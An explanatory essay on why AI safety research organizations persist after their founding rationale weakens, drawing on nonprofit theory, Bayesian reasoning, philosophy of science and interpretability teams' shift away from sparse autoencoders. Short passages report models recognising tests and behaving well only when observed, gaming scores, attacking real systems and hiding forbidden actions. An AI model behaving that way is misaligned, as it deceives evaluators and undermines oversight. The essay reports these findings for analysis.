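# Why Safety Research Organizations Persist After Their Founding Rationale Weakens

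## What safety research organizations are founded to do, and how their reasons can weaken

Safety research organizations are nonprofits, public institutes and companies, or teams inside them, whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of a technology through research. Their founders reason that a danger exists, that a certain line of research could reduce it, and that nobody else will do that research. Years later, this rationale may have lost much of its force while the staff, budget and research programme remain. Scholars have studied this pattern in charities, public agencies and firms. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because most AI safety organizations are young and the technology they study changes within months.

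Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more capable than people causing a catastrophe. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into five technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising work that people cannot check for themselves. Alignment research, one branch of the field, tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Interpretability research, another branch, examines the computation inside a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, to work out how it arrives at its outputs.

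Safety research is a small field compared with AI research as a whole. Of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 as purely about safety, which is under 3%. They left out preprints, so the true share may differ. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count posted on an online forum, puts interpretability among the three largest categories of technical safety work and lists another 49 organizations in policy, governance and advocacy. Such counts are imprecise. In the comments on that analysis, an employee of one centre said it was listed as having 25 full-time staff, though only perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

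### Where safety researchers work

Redwood Research, an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had ten staff when its leaders introduced it on a forum in October 2021. They planned to test whether ideas for aligning AI systems worked in practice, and they wanted to do work that "wouldn't have happened elsewhere". At the time, they were trying to modify a fiction-writing language model so that it never described anyone getting injured. The staff member who explained the project did not expect the method to work on the far more capable systems that Redwood cared about, but defended it as a useful step towards better methods. That is a sensible defence of early research, but it makes it hard to say what result would have counted as failure.

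Governments entered the field later, and in 2021 the same staff knew of no government agency that employed alignment researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the country's science ministry, now calls itself the first state-backed organization dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. It tests the most powerful models before their release, and in October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

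Other safety researchers work in teams inside AI companies, such as the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, where the parent company pays for the team and can close it. Some entire companies were also founded on a safety argument. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes how the founders set it up as a benefit corporation, a company that pursues a public purpose alongside profit, and gave control to a trust whose independent trustees have a duty to advance that purpose.

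In 2021, Redwood justified being a separate organization by arguing that it is difficult to stay focused on the problems most central to alignment in an institution with other business. Its staff also acknowledged that researchers outside the large companies may lose contact with the best machine-learning people and the newest technology. They guessed that company teams were less likely to do either very badly or very well.

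### How a nonprofit is funded and governed

A nonprofit may make a surplus, but the law bars it from paying that surplus to the people who control it, so the money goes back into its work. Lawyers call this restriction the nondistribution constraint.

Research nonprofits get most of their income from grants and donations. A foundation or public agency normally awards a grant for a fixed period, based on a written proposal. Restricted money must go to a particular use chosen by the giver, such as a three-year study of one method. Managers can spend unrestricted money on anything within the mission, and whatever they save of it becomes the organization's reserves. An organization that spends $4 million a year and has $6 million in reserves can operate for eighteen months without new funding.

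Restricted grants and large reserves can each help or hinder a change of course. A restricted grant keeps funding the method in the proposal after the first year's experiments have gone badly, unless someone asks the funder to release the money for something else. A large reserve lets managers drop a bad project without worrying about payroll, but it also lets them continue the project without having to persuade anyone.

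A board of directors oversees the managers, appoints the chief executive and approves the budget. A company's shareholders can vote its directors out, but a nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board often chooses its own successors. Hwang and Lund examine the substitutes for shareholder oversight and find them weak. Directors have legal duties to the organization, but few people have a reason to enforce them. In the United States, state attorneys general officially supervise nonprofits, but they generally lack the staff and the incentive to do it carefully. Donors could also monitor nonprofits, but may not do so closely enough.

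Hwang and Lund nevertheless think that many nonprofits do well, because a sincere purpose partly fills the role that shareholders have in companies. It gives managers a goal, motivates staff, and gives people connected with the organization grounds to protest when managers stray. As one sign of success, Hwang and Lund cite a study in which 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year and the rate for nonprofits was 0.7 percentage points lower. But for-profit hospitals closed mainly after poor financial results, so the figures are equally consistent with struggling nonprofits staying open. Hospitals are also an easy case, because they sell a service and patients can go elsewhere. The theory is about nonprofits funded mainly by business income, which excludes most safety nonprofits.

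When an organization is funded by donations, the people who pay for its work are not the people who benefit from it. A firm that creates value for a customer has generally found its source of revenue as well. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Essentials of Social Innovation* explains that a nonprofit that helps a beneficiary still has to find someone to pay for it. If a baker's bread gets worse, customers notice within days and sales fall, so the baker learns of the problem even if nobody complains. A laboratory whose safety method does not work gets no such warning from the public it was meant to benefit, because the public never bought the method and could not have told whether it worked. The foundation that did pay relies on the laboratory's own reports, so the laboratory's income can hold steady or grow for as long as those reports satisfy the foundation.

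These organizations often have very few people to satisfy. *Stanford Social Innovation Review* looked at 144 American nonprofits, created since 1970, that had grown to $50 million a year or more, and found that their money often came mostly from one kind of source. Some, including medical research institutes, relied on large grants from a few individuals or foundations, and the main donor was frequently also a founder. A single well-informed funder may notice failure faster than a crowd of customers would, but one who shares the founders' beliefs may not notice it at all.

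Henry Hansmann's theory of contract failure is a long-standing economic explanation of why people give money on these terms. It holds that buyers who cannot judge quality prefer a nonprofit because its managers cannot keep the money they would save by cheating. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, replied that the theory conflates donors with customers and helps explain nonprofits only where donors are paying. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes even the general claim that nonprofits are more trustworthy than firms. This debate concerns managers who know that the work is poor, so it leaves out research teams that sincerely believe in a method that does not work. Such a team is not cheating anyone, and a ban on paying out profits does not correct its mistake.

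The other kinds of organization have the same difficulty in different forms. A government institute answers to ministers and depends on a government budget. A company team depends on executives who may value it because it helps the product or the company's reputation. Anthropic has customers, but strong sales of Claude show only that people find it useful, not whether the company has made AI safer.

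### The founding rationale and how it weakens

A founding rationale has three premises: the problem is real, the chosen line of research can reduce it, and the organization contributes something that others would not have. Few founders give even rough numbers for these premises, but Redwood's staff did so for the first two in 2021. One of them put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25%, and guessed that it would be 15% if the field produced twice as much good alignment research and 35% if it produced half as much. The same person said they had made up the last two figures on the spot and might well change them after two hours' thought.

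The rationale depends on every premise being true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose that some founders are 90% sure that their problem is real. If it is, they give their approach a 30% chance of reducing it, and if the approach would work, they think it 50% likely that nobody else would have pursued it. The chance that the organization makes the difference they hope for is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%. If bad experimental results lower the 30% to 10%, the overall chance falls to 4.5%, which weakens the rationale without eliminating it. Whether a 4.5% chance is still worth funding depends on how large the harm is and what else the money could do, so a low probability alone does not show that the organization should close.

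A rationale can weaken in four common ways. The simplest is that somebody solves the problem. Imagine an institute set up to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning from home boilers. Twelve years later, every new boiler has a cheap valve that shuts off the gas, the old boilers have been scrapped, and the poisonings have stopped.

In other cases the problem turns out to be smaller than the founders thought, or a different one. Suppose a laboratory opens because its founders expect electric bus batteries to catch fire in crashes. Accident records then show that almost no fires start that way and that most start in badly wired charging stations, which the laboratory's battery chemists know little about.

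An organization's reasons can also weaken because its approach fails while the problem stays as bad as ever. For example, a team might spend three years building a detector that reads a chatbot's internal activity to tell whether it is lying, then find that the detector does no better than chance on each new generation of chatbots. It is hard to know how many such results should make the team give up, since a method can also fail through poor execution or lack of time.

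Finally, others may take over the work. For example, a nonprofit might start writing safety tests for delivery drones when no one else does. If the aviation regulator then hires forty engineers and publishes its own tests, which manufacturers have to pass, the nonprofit's tests add almost nothing. People at the nonprofit can easily miss this because their tests are as good as they ever were.

In AI today, the problem premise looks strong but the approach premise looks doubtful. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), the British prime minister quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute saying that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The institute also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful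 systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Growing danger and unreliable methods are a good reason to fund more research, but not to fund any particular method. An organization whose own method has failed can still truthfully cite the size of the danger.

### What persists, and when that is an error

An organization can persist by keeping its legal existence, staff and budget, by keeping its mission, or by keeping its approach, and it can change one of these without changing the others. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both kept their mission but changed their approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Google DeepMind team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to problems where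 it could measure progress directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, away from a full account of how models work and towards research likely to help safety work within about eighteen months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss misbehaviour.

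An organization's mission can also continue after the organization closes. Redwood, for example, counted among its possible benefits the skills its staff would take with them if other organizations hired them away. Concern is warranted instead when an organization keeps its approach after the evidence weighs against it, or keeps its budget after its work has stopped adding anything.

An organization is wrong to persist when, on the evidence available at the time, its people and money would do more good on another approach or in another organization. By the same standard, it is wrong to stop a slow line of research just before it produces results, though outsiders find that mistake harder to see because the results never appear. Researchers usually know first that a method is disappointing, but their jobs may depend on that method. Directors rely on what managers bring to the board, and funders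 on what the organization sends them.

In 2021 a forum user asked Redwood to imagine that it was 2027 and the organization had been useless despite hundreds of person-years of research, and to explain what had happened. A staff member listed poor execution, well-run projects that failed anyway, and successful projects that turned out not to matter, and called the last a big risk. The staff member also predicted that in most cases where Redwood failed to produce value, it would fail before spending a hundred researcher-years. That prediction is reliable only if someone with the authority to stop the work can tell in time that it is failing.

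## When a negative result should count against an approach

It is hard to tell in time that safety research is failing, because the disasters it should prevent are rare or have not happened yet. A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a method for preventing one works. Nobody has built the AI systems that worry researchers most, so researchers test their methods on today's models and hope the results carry over.

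Even a good result on today's models can mislead. Nanda and colleagues, explaining the change of approach at Google DeepMind, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was in a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

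A negative result can mislead too, because it may reflect poor execution rather than a poor idea. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. Palmer found no bacteria living in them and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it causes most ulcers. Palmer's study was careful, but a larger sample would not have helped, because the stain would have missed the bacterium in most patients who had it.

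### How far three bad years should lower a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a failure should matter. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that an approach can work. If it can, the team has a 40% chance of a clear success each year. If it cannot, the team still has a 5% chance each year of a result that only looks like a success.

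Of 1,000 approaches like this one, 300 would be able to work, and about 65 of those would go three years without a success (300 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Of the 700 that cannot work, about 600 would do the same (700 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). So about 65 of the 665 approaches with no success in three years can work, and the funder's estimate should fall from 30% to about 10%.

The answer changes a great deal if even a sound approach is slow to succeed. With a 10% chance of success per year, about 219 of the 300 workable approaches also go three years without a result, and the funder's belief that the approach is workable should fall only to 27%. It would take about twenty-five years without a result to bring it down to 10%. The same null result is weaker evidence in this case because a sound approach would probably have produced nothing either, and a null result is informative only to the extent that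 a sound approach would have produced a different one.

Poor execution weakens the evidence in the same way. If the team's mistakes make it miss half the successes it should have had, the 40% falls to 20%, and three years without a success leave the funder's estimate at 20%.

| Yearly chance of success if the approach can work | Yearly chance of a false success if it cannot | Belief after three years without success (from 30%) |
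|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 27% |
| 40% | 20% | 15% |

The last row of the table concerns false successes, which are a known problem in interpretability. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had not corrected for the large number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have random settings and so have learned nothing. If false successes are common, even hopeless approaches seldom go three years without an apparent success, so years without one are weaker evidence that an approach is hopeless. Successes are also weaker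 evidence that an approach works. One success in the first year would raise the funder's belief from 30% to 77% if the rate of false successes is 5%, but only to 46% if it is 20%.

The calculation also counts each year as a separate test. If a team repeats the same mistake every year, as a laboratory that kept using Palmer's stain would have, its three years of work are closer to one test than to three.

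In practice nobody measures the 40%. After three years without success, someone who likes the approach can decide that it was never likely to succeed quickly, and so keep nearly all of their original belief in it. Sometimes that is a fair correction, because the team has learned how hard the problem is. But it is also an excuse that is always available, which is one reason to write down the expected rate beforehand.

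### Lakatos and Feyerabend on when to give up

In work published around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme by how it changes over time, rather than by a single failed prediction. A programme in his sense has a hard core of ideas that its members will not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails.

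Lakatos thought it normal to adjust a theory's supporting assumptions after a failed prediction. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments yield new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away each failure after it has happened. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where they had calculated. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan. This looked just as reasonable at the time, but Vulcan did not exist.

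A funder can apply this test even without numbers. Suppose a team's lie detector fails on a new chatbot, and the team blames a change in how the company trained it. If the team also correctly predicts which other chatbots the detector will fail on, it has learned something about lying in chatbots. But a team that predicts nothing and offers a new excuse for each new model has a degenerating programme, even if it publishes a lot.

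Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 suggestion that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute this for a century, until chemists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37.

Paul Feyerabend replied that this concession meant nobody could use Lakatos's theory to decide when to abandon a programme. If a programme may recover after ten bad years, its supporters can justify waiting for an eleventh. The theory could give them a reason to stop only if it set a time limit, and any limit would have ruled out some of the recoveries that Lakatos wanted to allow.

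Lakatos never set a time limit for giving up on a degenerating programme. He answered that people may rationally stay with one as long as they admit the risk and keep an honest public record of how it is doing, though journal editors could refuse to publish their papers and research foundations could refuse to fund them. Feyerabend was right that this does not determine when to give up. But a foundation can stop funding a programme once it judges that another is a better use of the money, even if it cannot prove that the first is dead. A public record of failed and successful predictions helps it make that judgment.

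### Why a field may need stubborn groups

If every researcher judged the evidence well and pursued the approach most likely to work, they might all choose the same one. Philip Kitcher pointed out in a 1990 paper on how scientists divide their labour that the field can do better if some of them work on a less promising approach. Suppose ten groups choose between two methods. If all ten work on method A, it has a 63% chance of succeeding. If eight work on A and two on method B, A has a 60% chance and B has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one method works is then 68%, provided they succeed or fail independently.

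Kitcher also argued, more surprisingly, that ambition alone can produce this division. If each of the ten groups on A is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, each has a 6.3% chance of the credit. A group that is one of two on B has a 10% chance. So a scientist who wants the credit may choose B while believing that A is the better method. That incentive depends on rewards going to whoever succeeds, and it may be missing in a safety field where a few foundations fund only the approach they currently favour.

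The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a related danger, that a field gives up on a good approach too soon because everyone sees the same bad results. In his 2007 model, researchers choose repeatedly between two actions, such as using an old drug or a new one. They know the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In each round, each researcher tries the drug they currently favor 1,000 times, then updates that belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

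Researchers learn nothing about the new drug by trying the old one. If the new drug is better but an unlucky run of results convinces everyone that it is worse, they all stop using it and never discover the mistake. Zollman found that this happened more often when every researcher saw everyone else's results than when each saw only those of two neighbours in a ring. Researchers in the ring learned more slowly, but a bad run reached only a few of them at a time, so somebody usually kept testing the new drug.

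In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman showed that strong initial beliefs could protect a group in the same way, because stubborn researchers go on collecting data after others have given up. But when the researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they stayed divided and never settled on the better option. Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, a period in which people pursue different approaches before the evidence brings them together. The history of ulcer treatment fits this idea. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, after most researchers had abandoned the bacterial theory. He reported great success but could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. This example is picked with hindsight, though, and few people remember the doctors who were just as stubborn about treatments that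 did not work.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They found that having fewer contacts helped only when the two options were hard to tell apart, the researchers were few, and each round brought little data. With ten researchers, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

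AI safety arguably resembles the model's difficult cases, since the field is small and its evidence is noisy. But nobody has measured where it falls in the model's range, and a ring that needs a hundred times as many rounds would be a poor choice for a field whose subject changes within months. Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt that withholding information is the right remedy when information is scarce. They would prefer that researchers share everything but keep investigating both options, or that they meet a higher standard of evidence before dropping a theory. In another model they mention, some participants are biased and try only to persuade the others, and well-connected groups do better. An organization whose income depends on its method is more like those participants than like Zollman's honest but unlucky doctors. The need for transient diversity held up in every model they discuss.

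Another argument for patience is that long shots usually look like failures early on. An anonymous forum post, *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, makes this argument about charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. After a charity that worked on aid policy closed, the post raised the concern that people had begun to praise closures too readily. Results in aid policy may take years to appear. A project with a 20% chance of success may be worth funding if success would be valuable enough, but four out of five such projects will fail, and in the first year or two the one that eventually succeeds may look much like the others.

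A commenter with experience of AIM, a programme that helps people start charities, thought that founders still carry on too often when they should close. The commenter expected that, out of six new charities, closing the two weakest after two years and moving their staff and money to the two strongest would do more good. Closing two in six would be about double AIM's closure rate at the time. Neither side offered data on how the charities that carried on had turned out.

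None of these arguments shows that a particular organization is right to be stubborn. Suppose twelve groups work on a problem, and the field would do best if two of them stayed with an old method. Then the other ten have reason to drop it. If all twelve keep using it, each citing the value of diversity, the field has no diversity of methods. Diversity also doesn't make the old method more likely to work. The two groups that remain can believe it has a 10% chance and continue because nobody else is trying it, and a funder can knowingly pay them to do so. An organization that defends itself on these grounds therefore needs to know how many others are doing the same work, whether or not its own staff still believe in it.

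### Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have recently had to make this kind of judgement. The field's older aim, now often called ambitious interpretability, is to reverse-engineer a neural network completely. One obstacle is that single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described resolving superposition as the focus of the Anthropic team's research at the time.

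The main tool for this became the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They hope each item, called a latent, will correspond to one concept that a person can understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once listed its two main goals as studying the basic science of these autoencoders and scaling them to larger models.

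In 2025 members of that team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They reasoned that if the tool was ever going to help with ambitious tasks, it should already make something possible that simpler methods did not. They chose to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around the chatbot's refusals. The model was a version of Gemma 2, which Google publishes openly. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

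The rival method was a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's raw activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar examples, but thought a detector using only a few latents would do better on new ones because it would be based on the real concept rather than accidental patterns in the data.

The linear probe instead did better on the new examples. It scored 0.999 on them and 1.0 on familiar examples, where 1.0 means that it ranked every harmful request above every harmless one. A detector that used a single latent could not fit even the training examples. With about twenty latents, it fit them and did well on further examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the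 autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity scored 0.048 lower on the new examples than probes trained on the raw activity, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

The comparison was not perfectly fair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team find a flaw in the data, and cleaning the data also helped the linear probe. Only the harmless examples had contained questions, so a detector could have relied on question marks instead of signs of harm. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could catch problems of this kind too.

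Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled. Or the existing autoencoders may have learned the concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. After the failure, they also became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the linear probe, which means they lowered their estimate of how often a sound approach would pass this test. Their reasons seem good, and they were open about the change, but it still made the result weaker evidence against the approach. They called their findings "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own".

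A run of failures elsewhere persuaded them. Other researchers had found sparse autoencoders disappointing for further kinds of detection, for making a model forget things, and for steering its behaviour. No single result was strong evidence, but if the tool were a great step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks where it beat simpler methods. Suppose that a transformative tool would beat simple methods on half of such tasks and an ordinary tool on a tenth of them. Someone who initially saw a 30% chance that the tool was transformative would then lower that to about 4% after four failures in a row.

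That figure depends on the four tests being independent, and they were not entirely independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the Google DeepMind results and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. These researchers did not want a negative result, however. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that study, the team wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising results had repeatedly vanished once they found a strong enough simple method to compare with. Another group later also found poor performance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features in advance, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of them.

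The Google DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon them, and it still recommended them for exploring unexplained behaviour. It also guessed that the field had invested too much in them.

### Two teams change direction

The larger change came in December 2025, when the same team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its aim. Failure clearly played a part. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both their own and other people's, and thought they should have found out sooner. For much of 2024 they had judged autoencoders by how accurately these reconstructed a network's activity with few latents. They could not tell from a better score what the tool could do, so the scores could hardly count for or against the approach. They felt they had learned little in the first six months after the method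 became prominent about whether it would lead to understanding.

New needs mattered too. Recent models show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as recognising tests or gaming their scores, so researchers can now study problems that used to be hypothetical. Many existing interpretability techniques also struggle with long chains of reasoning and with models that act over many steps. The team said its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed likely to do more good, rather than the disappointment or the changes in AI. It denied that it was under pressure to prove itself useful to Google, though an outsider cannot easily check that. The timing suggests that failure was a large part of the reason for the change, since the poor results on autoencoders came first and the team discussed them again at length when it explained the wider change.

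At Anthropic, new needs appear to have mattered more. Lindsey, announcing the team's new priorities in December 2026, began with the demand for interpretability in current safety work. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Monitoring models' internal activity directly had also become more urgent, because newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can do more without written reasoning. Lindsey acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. But the announcement does not rest on a direct comparison that the older approach lost, like the one at Google DeepMind. A team might well have made the same change even if the older research had been going tolerably, because the newer work had become so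 urgent.

Other researchers, including those at Redwood Research, had left earlier, but some people still defend the older aim of full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, gives two reasons for pursuing it. Full understanding could settle whether a model is scheming when its outward behaviour fits either answer, and knowing why a safety method works makes it easier to predict when it will stop working on later models. As a sign of progress, the author compares a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour, which involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, with recent explanations of similar behaviours that need about half a dozen channels and neurons. Lakatos would have looked for this kind of improvement, though the recent explanations come from small models built to be easier to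 interpret. The author also concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. One supporter in the comments considered an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That may be right, but on that schedule three years without success would barely count against an agenda.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues agree that some of the field should pursue curiosity-driven research, and they describe reverse-engineering as one bet among several. They disagree with its defenders mainly about where the next researcher should go. They admit they find it hard to tell whether too many people are still working on the ambitious version, and Kitcher's argument depends on knowing this. A critic in the comments on their post worries more about researchers'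 temperament than their numbers, arguing that those who choose only work whose benefits they can foresee will miss the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

The boldest defence of the older aim is that the failures were never evidence against it. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence of superposition. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model that shaped the field's thinking. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design and weak tools for examining it. With ordinary improvements to the design, and with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

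If that holds for language models too, sparse autoencoders were an attempt to untangle something that was mostly not tangled. Their poor results would then be weak evidence about whether people can reverse-engineer a network, much as Palmer's slides were weak evidence about bacteria. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The older aim was to explain how millions of neurons together produce a decision, and recognising what single neurons respond to is only part of that.

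## Survival without success: how often failing organizations last

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its main aim within a year of publishing its worst results, but other organizations continue for decades without doing what they were founded to do. In their 1989 book *Permanently Failing Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Zucker used the title phrase for organizations that survive for years without achieving their stated goals.

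Meyer and Zucker argued that performance and persistence have different causes, whereas economists had long expected competition to replace inefficient organizations with better ones. Owners and funders want results, while staff depend on the organization for pay, clients for a service, and suppliers for orders. All of them want it to continue while it does well. When results get worse, the owners would rather put their money elsewhere, but staff, clients and suppliers would lose as much from a closure as before. They resist it, and they gain more say as the owners lose interest.

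Managers of failing organizations also tend to avoid strategies that might improve performance. Ragsdale explains in *Are we a sector defined by our permanently failing organizations?* that these strategies often carry a risk of outright failure. Suppose a laboratory's old method has no prospect of an important result, but its reports please the funder enough to give the laboratory a 95% chance of surviving the next five years. A new method has a 30% chance of an important result, but the laboratory has only a 60% chance of surviving the switch. Someone who cared only about the danger the laboratory studies would switch. Most staff also care about keeping their jobs, so they can prefer the old method without being cynical.

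Ragsdale, who writes about the arts, thinks arts nonprofits are especially likely to survive without succeeding, because they have no owners and their goals are hard to measure. AI safety nonprofits have no owners either, and their goals are at least as hard to measure. But people who depend on an organization sometimes choose to close it. The Traveling Jewish Theater existed to create original work, and its members saw no reason to go on once they concluded that they could survive only by staging plays that many other companies could stage just as well.

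### Why reliable organizations may outlast adaptable ones

In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a different explanation, which doesn't require anyone to defend a failing organization. People prefer to deal with organizations that deliver consistently and can account for what they did. Organizations do this by repeating their routines, and well-established routines are hard to change. The organizations that survive will therefore tend to be those that resist change, which is called structural inertia. Hannan describes this as a theorem, in which inertia follows from selection among organizations.

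In this theory, changing course is dangerous even when the new course is better. An old organization that replaces its goals or core technology loses some of the routines and relationships that protected it and is, for a while, as vulnerable as a new one. A later version of the theory, in *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004), adds that selection favours inertia more strongly when an organization's parts are intricately connected and its structure is opaque.

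Hannan and Freeman's argument depends on some process selecting among organizations, and Understanding Society's *How organizations adapt* (2017) points out that markets do this poorly for public agencies and nonprofits. Funders can select among them instead, by dropping grantees that miss deadlines or keep changing their plans. That would favour reliable organizations without favouring effective ones, especially if funders prefer not to know about failure.

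In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (2016), Boin, Kofman and colleagues tested the theory on 142 independent US federal agencies between 1933 and 2011. They measured adaptation by changes in each agency's official mission statement. Forty-two agencies never changed theirs, while thirteen did so at least twenty times. Overall, changing the mission statement had no clear effect on survival.

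Agencies that changed their mission in the year before a new law affecting them had more than seven times the usual risk of ending, while those that changed it within two years after such a law had a lower risk than usual. If changing early caused the higher risk, an agency whose method is failing would be safer waiting to be told to change than changing on its own. But the data included only about fifty early changes in 4,885 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), and the researchers could identify them only by the laws that came later. Some of these agencies were probably already in trouble and changed their mission because they expected the law.

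### How often public agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) is the best-known early count of how many government agencies survive. Of the 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (15%) were gone by 1973. Kaufman admitted that his sample was biased towards survival because it consisted mostly of agencies that carried out core state functions (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 2010). His method also missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

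In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 agencies from their creation, starting in 1946. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

The samples cover different lengths of time, so the last column of the table divides the number of endings by the number of agency-years.

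| Study | Agencies | Share that ended | Endings per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 existing in 1923 | 15% by 1973 | about 0.3 |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 59% by 1997 | 3.8 |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal | 63 created from 1933 to 1936 | 75% by 2007 | 2.5 |
| Boin and colleagues, independent agencies | 142 listed from 1933 to 2011 | 52% by 2011 | 1.5 |

Half of a group of new agencies would be gone in about eighteen years at Lewis's rate, and in around two centuries at Kaufman's.

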